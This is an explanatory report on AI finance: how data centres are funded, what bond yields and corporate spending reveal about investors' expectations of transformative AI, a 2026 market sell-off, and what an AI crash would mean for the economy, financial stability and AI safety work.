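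Meta has a similar arrangement for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, but Meta, the tenant, provides the guarantee itself. Funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the project and Meta owns 20%. Lenders supplied about $27 billion in 2025. Meta can leave after four years, but it has promised to cover part of the shortfall if the site is then worth less than an agreed amount. Meta can pay that from its advertising profits, so its lenders depend much less on AI making money than Anthropic's do.

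## What interest rates and spending reveal about expectations of transformative AI

Lenders to AI data centres need the tenants to keep paying rent, but the interest rate that lenders to the US government accept depends little on any one AI company's profits. That rate depends more on how much the lenders expect to need the money when it is repaid, which would change if they thought AI would make everyone much richer or kill them.

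### Why bonds may be a better guide than shares

High AI share prices don't prove that investors expect transformative AI. An AI company can make huge profits by taking sales from other software firms, with little effect on the wider economy. Expecting transformative AI could even lower share prices. Investors who fear extinction put no value on profits after it, and those who expect very fast growth want a higher return, which reduces the present value of future profits.

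A US Treasury bond pays fixed amounts on fixed dates. Its yield is the yearly return to a buyer who holds it until the last payment, so the yield falls when the price rises. The real interest rate is the yield minus expected inflation. Investors can observe it fairly directly from Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices. AI doesn't change the promised payments on these bonds, so a change in their price mostly reflects how much investors value having money later.

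### How growth and danger affect the real interest rate

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula:

real interest rate = impatience + risk aversion × expected growth

Impatience is the return people want just for waiting. Risk aversion measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much, and at 2, a quarter as much. Growth means growth in consumption per person.

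Suppose impatience is 1%, risk aversion is 1 and people expect to be 1% richer next year. Someone who lends $100 for a year wants $1 for waiting and another $1 because, once they are richer, they will value each dollar about 1% less. The real interest rate is therefore 2%. If people expected to be 30% richer, the rate would be 31%. Chow and colleagues use 30% because they count AI as transformative if it raises world economic growth above that rate.

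The risk of extinction also raises interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. A 2% annual chance of extinction adds about two percentage points, just as greater impatience would.

Uncertainty about growth lowers interest rates. A dollar is worth much more to people who turn out poor than to people who turn out rich, so people who don't know which they will be save more and accept a lower return. If growth follows a bell curve, the formula subtracts half the variance of growth times the square of risk aversion. The table keeps impatience at 1%.

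| What people expect | Real rate, risk aversion 1 | Real rate, risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% growth | 2% | 3% |
| 30% growth | 31% | 61% |
| 1% growth and a 2% yearly chance of extinction | 4% | 5% |
| 1% growth on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points | 1.5% | 1% |

The formula also shows why share prices are hard to interpret. If a share's dividends grow at the same rate as the economy, the share is worth next year's dividend divided by the difference between the real interest rate and the growth rate. With a risk aversion of 1, the price is 100 times the dividend at any growth rate. With a risk aversion of 2, raising growth from 1% to 2% lowers the price from 50 times the dividend to 33 times.

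Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates using inflation-protected bonds and professional forecasts for 89 countries. Real rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth, and in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates also tended to come before faster growth. The evidence is limited, despite the number of countries, because the bonds have existed for only a few decades and the ten-year periods studied overlap. Several earlier studies, most of which had to estimate expected inflation, found a weak or even negative link. No country in the data grew at close to 30% a year.

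The link between expected growth and interest rates could also fail for AI in particular. If people care only about being richer than their neighbours, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. They would also have no reason to save less if AI kept inventing goods they badly wanted, because an extra dollar would stay valuable however rich they became. Expectations of extinction should still raise rates in every model that Chow and colleagues considered.

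### What the level of real rates can show

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in a January 2023 blog post. They noted that real interest rates for the next 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

Low interest rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of transformative AI, but much weaker evidence that they dismiss it. Suppose growth will be 1% a year for 20 years and then 30% a year for ten. With impatience of 1% a year and risk aversion of 1, the 30-year real rate should be about 11%. If investors see only a 10% chance of that boom, and otherwise expect growth to stay at 1%, the rate should be just 2.3%, compared with 2% if they see no chance of it. An extra dollar would be worth very little to them in the boom, so a 10% chance of it lowers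 the value of a 30-year bond by a little under 10%, which raises the rate by only about 0.3 percentage points.

The actual yield on 30-year TIPS was 2.7% in May 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. In this example, that yield fits a 20% chance of the boom and steady growth of 1.7% a year with no boom equally well.

### Bond yields around the release of new AI models

Economists can avoid some of this ambiguity by looking at how yields change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) is the most detailed study of this kind. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Yields fell on average, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release.

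Many other events move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test to judge whether chance could explain the falls:

1. They measured the change in yields around the real release dates.
2. They picked the same number of random trading days from each year and measured the change around those.
3. They repeated the second step 5,000 times.
4. They calculated how often random dates gave a result as extreme as the real one.

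Picking dates year by year matters because 16 of the 30 releases came in 2025. For ten-year Treasuries, random dates matched the real result less than 1% of the time when the window ran from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, and 4% of the time when it ran from 30 before to 30 after, which covers the full six weeks. Adjusting for the many maturities tested raises these figures to 3.9% and 13.2%, so only the shorter window's result meets the usual 5% standard.

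The permutation test assumes that laboratories don't time their releases in response to one another, but they may well do so. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also ran a test that kept the release dates fixed and shifted the whole history of yields by up to 199 trading days. After the same adjustment, the figures were 8% and 15%. This test is less sensitive because releases after early July 2025 had to be left out, but its results make the finding look suggestive rather than firm.

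The results are stronger when the releases are grouped by whether forecasts of AI's arrival moved earlier or later. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17, with an adjusted figure of 0.7% for the shorter window, while the changes around the 13 were small enough to be chance.

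Yields fell on good news about AI progress but, oddly, didn't rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news was also good, just less so. Around the 13 releases, forecasters still became slightly more confident that human-level AI would arrive before 2040. Most of that evidence comes from 2022 and 2023, though, because the forecast was above 95% from late 2023 on and had little room to rise.

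The falls began 10 to 15 trading days, or two to three weeks, before a release. That is a long time for bond traders to be ahead of the news, although outsiders sometimes get early access. The evaluator METR, for example, had GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price mostly moved no differently around releases than around random dates.

### What the falls would mean in the standard formula

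Andrews and Farboodi used TIPS (inflation-protected Treasury bonds) to work out the real interest rates that investors expect more than ten years ahead. These rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points more around an average release than around other dates. Dividing by a risk aversion of 2 gives a drop in expected yearly consumption growth of 0.049 points per release, or 1.47 points over 30 releases. American consumption per person has historically grown by about 2% a year, so investors would have had to lower their growth expectations by most of that amount during a boom in AI shares.

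The same fall could mean that investors saw less chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering. Their estimate of the yearly chance would have had to drop by 0.098 percentage points per release, or 2.93 points in total. That is hard to believe, because they would have had to start with an estimate of at least 2.9% a year in late 2022, before most of them had thought about AI.

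Ordinary bonds also rose in price relative to inflation-protected bonds (TIPS) at long maturities. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability alone should leave their relative price unchanged. The shift suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation.

In the September 2025 version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the falls in yields to mean that investors expected lower growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome. In the 2026 version, they keep the calculation but call the assumptions behind it implausible. They conclude only that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, without saying whether investors have become more or less hopeful.

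Even that conclusion may be too strong. The falls suggest that bond investors react to AI news, but a technology that modestly lowered inflation or improved the government's finances could also move yields by a tenth of a point.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Faster growth might make government debt safer. Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that tax revenue grows with the economy while most federal spending does not. By the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points slower for ten years, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect, leaving more money to pay bondholders.

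They estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion, or about 4%, to the value of US government debt and lower yields by about 0.7 points if investors fully priced it in. Across 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by an average of 0.09 points in a fifteen-day window. By that estimate, each release would have added about 0.013 points to expected growth, and all 17 together about 0.2 points, which is far more believable than a loss of 1.47 points.

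However, Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against a US default mostly didn't change around the releases. Investors may worry more that the government will let inflation erode its debts, a risk this insurance doesn't cover. But that wouldn't easily explain why yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. Congress could also give the extra revenue away, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003.

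Ricardo Caballero argues that most of the gains from AI go to wealthy households, which save a large part of any extra income. Some of those savings go into bonds, which pushes yields down even if everyone expects to become richer. Lower rates then help support high AI share prices.

Caleb Maresca offers a gloomier explanation. AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, while the people who set the price of safe bonds depend mainly on wages. If those people expect to become poorer, they will want to save more, so yields can fall even as economic growth speeds up. By contrast, in his earlier paper, as Blockworks describes it, people race to invest before AI takes over most work, because their wealth at that point will determine their share of AI's earnings, and this pushes rates up. The same belief about AI can therefore raise or lower rates, depending on how the gains are divided.

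In a simpler version, from the investment firm PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, workers who fear losing their jobs save more and buy safe assets. The same motive might lead them to buy AI shares as insurance. But Americans have been saving less of their income since AI became widely known, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more?* (2026).

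That evidence counts more against PIMCO's explanation than against Caballero's. The official saving rate leaves out gains on shares. A household that gains $1 million on its shares and spends $30,000 of the gain appears to be saving less, although it has kept the other 97%. Such households lower bond yields only if they move some of that wealth into bonds.

### Closed and open-weight models

Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the company that made them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around open ones. With both kinds together, the change was close to zero.

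Closed and open models use similar technology, so if the contrast is real, investors must be reacting to something besides technical progress. Closed models may concentrate profits in a few companies, while open ones spread the gains and require many firms to invest in their own systems. This difference would fit Caballero's and Maresca's explanations better than the argument about government debt, since faster growth should help the government as much when it comes from an open model as from a closed one.

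Björkegren warns that the sample is small, and in some of his tests the rise in yields around open releases was hard to distinguish from their general trend. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, although that difference was Andrews and Farboodi's strongest result. They found a similar but weaker pattern after adding 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek.

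### What companies' spending implies about growth

Wachter and Wachter's estimate of a 2.7-fold jump in AI's productivity comes from what companies spend on data centres. They add up capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022 and which they expect to total $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. Then they work out the jump at which that spending breaks even:

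1. They assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year and that the $155 billion only replaced it. The companies therefore started with $620 billion of equipment.
2. If AI becomes *m* times as productive, the companies want *m* times as much equipment, or $620 billion × *m*.
3. Over four years, they have to replace the old equipment once, pay for the expansion, and replace a quarter of the larger stock three times. In billions of dollars, that costs 155 + 620 × (*m* − 1) + 465 × *m*.
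4. Setting this equal to 2,452 gives *m* = 2.7.

Because AI started at about 3% of the economy, a 2.7-fold jump adds just 5% to GDP by 2030. That is still far more than the 0.7% productivity gain over ten years that the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 by looking at which tasks AI could do.

To allow for further breakthroughs, Wachter and Wachter add a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. The last column uses a risk aversion of 3, and its baseline is a real rate of 3.6% without AI.

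| Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | 3.8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | 4.0% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | 4.2% |

Only the first row follows from the spending. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. Even the last row falls short of Elon Musk's May 2026 prediction that the economy would probably double within five or six years.

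Their best-known result, long-run growth of about 7% a year, comes from share prices instead. They assume that investors require a real return of about 8% on shares. The S&P 500 pays dividends of about 1% of its price, so investors must expect dividends to grow about 7% a year. This probably overstates growth in total payouts, because companies also buy back shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster. If buybacks return another 1.5% a year, the implied growth in total payouts drops to about 5%.

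### Why spending and bond yields may disagree

Companies are spending as if AI will become much more productive, but bond yields have tended to fall when AI improves. These facts conflict less than they seem to, because a company building a data centre is forecasting its own sales, some of which it will take from other firms, while bond buyers care about their own future standard of living. Companies may also build because they fear their rivals, in which case they expect less growth than their spending suggests.

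The growth the spending requires is also too small to show up clearly in yields. An extra 5% of GDP over seven years, followed by normal growth, should raise the 30-year real rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, assuming a risk aversion of 1.

Larger gains may not raise yields much either if they are uncertain enough. With a risk aversion of 3, the real rate in Wachter and Wachter's model rises by at most about half a percentage point, even with long-run growth near 7%. They add that faster growth would make US debt safer, which could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise. Treasury yields might then hardly change even if investors expected a great deal from AI.

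A fall in yields is harder to explain. Companies that build data centres compete with other borrowers for money, which should push rates up. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, modestly raised his estimate of the long-run real rate because of higher productivity, and expects AI to raise it further. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, argues that AI will be "structurally disinflationary", which would allow lower rates for some time. Investors who expected the central bank to act on Warsh's view would buy bonds on good AI news. But that can't explain much of what happened to yields around AI releases in 2023 and 2024, well before he became chair.

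### The rise in real rates since 2020 and yields in 2026

Long-term real rates have risen over the decade as a whole. In *Proof Pending* (2026), the investment firm AllianceBernstein read the high long-term yields of June 2026 as a sign that markets expect AI to support faster growth.

In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested whether AI news could explain the rise in the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But during three-day windows around AI releases, four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits accounted for only about a fifth of the rise, and news from the Federal Reserve for none of it, so Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

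Their result supports Andrews and Farboodi's finding on the direction of the change but suggests a much smaller total effect. Three-day windows would miss most of a fall that begins two or three weeks before a release. Either investors learn about new models that early, or something other than AI caused part of the larger fall.

Neither study shows whether yields also fell around the models released in 2026. The last release in Andrews and Farboodi's sample is GPT-5.2, from 11 December 2025, and Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates stop at the end of that year. The high yields of mid-2026 don't rule out such falls, because yields can fall around releases and rise by more on other days. PIMCO found this pattern in an earlier period, when yields would have risen by a cumulative two percentage points without the AI release days.

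The yields of 2026 show that bond investors were not confident of explosive growth. In March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Two months later the 30-year real yield was 2.7%, far below the roughly 11% that investors would have required if they had been certain of the boom in the earlier example.

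## What a fall in AI prices would damage

AI shares sold off in the autumn of 2026 under several pressures, including high bond yields. The sell-off gave investors a limited indication of what a crash might do. The S&P 500 peaked on 6 October and had fallen by more than 10%, which investors call a correction, by 20 November.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

| | By the close on 20 November | Afterwards |
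|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | more than 10% below its record | up 7.1% by 2 December |
| Nasdaq Composite | below its level at the start of the year | up 9.2% by 2 December |
| Nvidia | down more than 25% in November | up about 31% on 23 November |
| Anthropic | $88.30, down 9.1% on its second day | briefly below its $83 offer price, then $121.04 on 3 December |

The figures for the November falls come from NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026), and the later index levels come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). Chipmakers did worst. An index of their shares lost 10.7% on 20 November and 11.7% over the month, according to 钛媒体.

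Investors had doubted for weeks that AI companies could earn enough to justify their spending. In the midterm elections, candidates who wanted to slow data-centre construction won seats, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December. Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, recounts that Huang then resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after revelations about his private life. Nvidia's board reinstated him eleven days later, and the company's market value rose from roughly $3 trillion to $4 trillion in a day.

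Huang's exit made the sell-off worse but did not start it. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion of value in November up to the 20th. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in the last week of that period alone, so Nvidia's fall accounts for a quarter of their loss at most. Some of the rest may have been due to Huang, because many AI companies depend on Nvidia. When he returned, the S&P 500 gained nearly 5% by noon. Nvidia made up roughly a twentieth of the index, so its jump accounts for only about 1.5 points of that gain. But his return left the doubts about spending unresolved, as one fund manager pointed out in AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026).

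OpenAI's fundraising ran into trouble before Huang resigned. It had cut its asking price in October, as Dina reported, and by early December it had collected no more than $15 billion of the $30 billion it first sought. Anthropic raised $119.5 billion during the same sell-off, so investors were choosing between AI companies. Lenders also became more demanding. SpaceX had to offer 8.3% on a $32 billion debt sale, according to *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That was over three percentage points more than the US government was paying on ten-year bonds.

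The S&P 500 gained 5.6% in the week after its low, its best week since April 2025 (AP's *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026)). By 2 December it had recovered less than two thirds of its losses. Anthropic's shares recovered much faster and were 46% above their offer price by 3 December.

The sell-off did little visible harm outside financial markets. Most shares outside technology rose on 20 November, and American consumers became more confident that month. The people with the largest shareholdings did report worse personal finances in the University of Michigan's survey, but it closed on 16 November, before the steepest falls. A longer decline could do more harm. Chris Larkin, a trading executive at the broker E*Trade, told Lichtenberg that five of the 15 corrections since 1983 had turned into bear markets, or falls of at least 20%.

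### How lower share prices reduce household spending

People tend to spend less when their shares lose value, even if they don't sell any. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek (2021) estimated this effect by comparing American counties where residents owned many shares with counties where they owned few. They found that annual spending changes by about 3.2 cents for each dollar that stock-market wealth rises or falls.

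Suppose AI-linked shares fall by half and all other shares by a tenth:

1. AI-linked companies made up about 44% of the S&P 500 in late 2025, so the index falls by 0.44 × 50% + 0.56 × 10% = 27.6%.
2. American households own roughly $60 trillion of shares, including those in funds and pensions. If their holdings fall as much as the index, they lose $16.6 trillion.
3. At 3.2 cents per dollar, they spend about $530 billion a year less.

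That is about 2.4% of household consumption, or 1.6% of GDP. The next table shows estimates for falls and responses of different sizes. The S&P 500 lost 49% between 2000 and 2002.

| Overall fall in shares | Wealth lost | Yearly spending lost at 2 cents | At 3.2 cents | At 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.0 trillion | $120 billion | $190 billion | $300 billion |
| 27.6% | $16.6 trillion | $330 billion | $530 billion | $830 billion |
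| 49% | $29.4 trillion | $590 billion | $940 billion | $1,470 billion |

Spending responds over a year or two, so a fall that reverses within weeks, like most of November's, should have a much smaller effect than the one in the first row. GDP would fall by less than consumption, because some of the goods people stopped buying would have been imports.

Gita Gopinath, formerly the second most senior official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reached a similar answer in The Economist in October 2025. She calculated that a crash as severe as the dot-com one would cost American households more than $20 trillion. It would cut consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about two points, before counting any fall in investment. Her figures imply that households would cut spending by a little under 4 cents for each dollar of wealth they lost. Foreign investors would lose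 more than $15 trillion.

The richest tenth of households own nearly nine tenths of the shares held by households, so most families would lose little wealth directly, but they could still lose work if wealthy shareholders spent less. Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the highest-earning tenth of Americans did nearly half of all consumer spending, so restaurants, builders and airlines depend heavily on the people who would lose the most. Some rich shareholders, however, never raised their spending when their shares went up, and have no reason to cut it if the gain disappears.

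### Cancelled construction

A crash would also make it harder to pay for data centres. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building them had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or roughly $100 billion a year. The effect is small compared with the sums spent because most of the money goes on imports, especially chips. Adding the extra consumption from higher share prices brings his estimate to about 0.6%.

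If construction stopped completely, the direct loss to US output would therefore be about a fifth of the $530 billion in the example. Furman's figure for the share-price effect, also about $100 billion, is much smaller than the example's. The example assumes a fall that removes more spending than the boom had added by November 2026 and erases gains that have little to do with AI.

Countries that export chips and memory would lose more relative to their size. Taiwan's share index fell 5.65% on 20 November and had its worst week since 1997, while the main indices in Japan and South Korea each lost about 5% that day. In the United States, the damage would fall mainly on electricians, equipment makers and towns that had counted on tax revenue from a new site.

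A fall in AI prices might help other borrowers. The Bank of England thinks AI companies' demand for money may be pushing up real interest rates worldwide, so a collapse in that demand should make mortgages and business loans cheaper. Central banks could also cut rates, as the Federal Reserve did in 2001, from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year. Cutting rates would be harder if inflation stayed high. In early December 2026 traders still expected the Fed to raise rates, and oil cost about $95 a barrel.

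### Lenders, insurers and pension funds

The Bank of England expects the large cloud companies to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts these companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. Much of that is promised payments for future leases and computing, so lenders would not lose all of it if AI failed.

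Losses would be larger on debt that depends on a single project or a weaker tenant. Insurers own some of this debt through private credit funds. For example, an insurer with $100 billion of assets that owes its policyholders $92 billion has $8 billion of capital to absorb losses. If 5% of its assets were data-centre loans and those loans lost 40% of their value, it would lose $2 billion, a quarter of its capital. If the share were 20%, the same loss rate would use up all of its capital. Outsiders can't easily tell which insurers are closer to the second case, because these loans rarely trade.

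Investors who borrow to buy shares can spread the damage to markets unrelated to AI. A hedge fund with $10 million of its own money and $40 million of loans can own $50 million of shares. After a 10% fall, it owns $45 million of shares but has $5 million of its own money left. To keep its holdings at five times its own money, it must sell $20 million of assets. If AI shares have become hard to sell, a fund that also holds government bonds may sell those instead. The Bank found that hedge funds made the autumn's falls worse by reducing their borrowing, though other markets were barely affected.

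Pension funds mostly don't borrow to buy shares, so they can wait for a recovery, but many of their members can't. In the example above, a saver with 60% of a pension in an S&P 500 index fund would lose about 17% of the pension. Someone thirty years from retirement has time to recover and can buy more shares cheaply in the meantime, but a new retiree has to sell at the lower price to pay for living costs. Employers or taxpayers bear the loss when a pension guarantees a fixed income.

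### What central banks and the IMF have warned about

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thinks this makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. According to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, the Bank considered share prices high by some measures even after the autumn's falls, and heavily dependent on AI companies earning the profits investors expect.

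None of the three institutions below predicts a crash.

| Institution | What it treats as already happening | What it treats as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, November 2026 | closer links between AI lenders, investors and suppliers; limited spread of the autumn's losses; a resilient British financial system | a severe shock in which investors with losses on shares also sell government bonds |
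| IMF, January 2026 | strong technology investment supporting world growth of about 3.3% in 2026 | a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit, cutting that growth by 0.4 percentage points |
| US Federal Reserve, November 2025 | high share prices relative to profits | a change in sentiment about AI, which about three in ten of the market contacts it surveyed named as a risk |

The Bank of England's assessment deserves the most weight because it came after the sell-off and most of the year's borrowing. The IMF's figure of 0.4 points is for a moderate fall, so a crash on the scale of 2000–2002 would do more damage. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said in October that shocks could follow if company earnings or productivity gains fell short, but he did not say how likely that was (The News International's *AI boom could trigger severe market shocks, Bank of England warns* (2026)).

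Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Dario Amodei in October that Anthropic's listing could bring volatility and risk into the financial system (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). A listing does expose more savers to the company, but Anthropic's debts and contracts would endanger lenders and suppliers even if it had stayed private.

### Which AI companies could keep going

A crash would leave existing models and chips in place. What it would change is who could afford to train the next models.

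| Company | Sources of money after a crash | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta | profits from search, shopping, software and advertising | shareholders may demand cuts; Alphabet and Meta were already spending more cash than they generated |
| Anthropic | about $264 billion available after its listing, including a credit line | compute commitments of about $900 billion |
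| OpenAI | what remains of its 2026 funding rounds, plus revenue | expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026 |
| SpaceX and xAI | $75 billion from its listing, plus rockets and satellites | already paying 8.3% to borrow |
| Safe Superintelligence | $3 billion raised by April 2025 | no product to sell |

OpenAI looks the most exposed of the large companies. The $11 billion to $15 billion it had collected from its autumn round would cover only three to four months of spending at its 2026 rate. It has money left from its March round but has not published its cash balance. OpenAI could respond by cutting research, showing more advertising or selling a larger stake to a rich partner. Anthropic could survive until early 2030 even if its revenue halved immediately.

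A small laboratory might also survive for years without revenue. If Safe Superintelligence spent $500 million a year, its $3 billion would last six years, and a glut of chips would let it buy more computing power with the same money. Its larger problem would be keeping staff whose shares had lost most of their value while Google or Meta could still offer them cash.

### Whether a crash would make AI safer

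Some people who fear advanced AI would welcome a crash. Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser, made the case in a 2024 LessWrong post, *An AI crash is our best bet for restricting AI*. Companies with less money would build fewer data centres and spend less on lobbying, and researchers and governments would have more time to prepare.

If spending on training stayed flat, a hundredfold gain in the effective computing power behind a frontier model would take about 3.3 years instead of 1.8, according to a rough estimate based on figures from Epoch AI. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the computing power used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Better training methods were also halving the computing needed about every eight months, equivalent to a further 2.8-fold gain a year. Together these make effective computing power grow about 13-fold a year. Much of the growth in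 computing comes from spending more. Without that increase, cheaper and better chips would multiply computing power by only about 1.4 a year, and the combined growth would drop to about fourfold.

So a crash that froze spending might delay AI progress by a year and a half over that period. The delay could be shorter, because laboratories could move idle chips from serving customers to training, and AI that speeds up research would reduce the new money needed for progress. It could be longer if researchers had too few chips to test new methods.

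Extra time is useful only if people spend it on safety, and a crash could make that less likely. Politicians who had seen AI companies fail might conclude that the technology was mostly hype and drop plans to regulate it. Safety teams bring in little direct revenue, so managers may cut them early. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team during a round of 10,000 job cuts, two months after announcing a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI. Safety teams are not guaranteed protection during a boom either. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligence, and it dissolved the team less than a year later.

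Independent safety research could suffer at the same time, because many of its donors made their money in technology. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022, its charitable fund, then a major funder of AI safety, stopped paying grants. Anthropic's founders have pledged stock worth $163 billion at the early December price. If the share price fell by half, the value of the pledges would too, and the founders might give more slowly while they waited for a recovery.

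The largest companies are the most likely to survive a crash. Google or Microsoft could buy struggling laboratories, hire their researchers and rent empty data centres cheaply. With fewer companies at the frontier, governments would have fewer to supervise, and the survivors might feel less pressure to race. But a handful of executives would have more control over the technology, which Sam Altman says he fears. Competition with China would also continue, since Alibaba and DeepSeek's parent can pay for research without American investors.

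The most dangerous period might come before a company fails. At OpenAI's 2026 rate of spending, a three-month delay for extra testing would use up about $11 billion, as much as the company had received from the first part of its autumn funding round. A company with years of cash can afford that delay, but one that needs a successful release to attract its next investors has a strong reason to skip the extra testing, and its shareholders have little left to lose if the release goes wrong.
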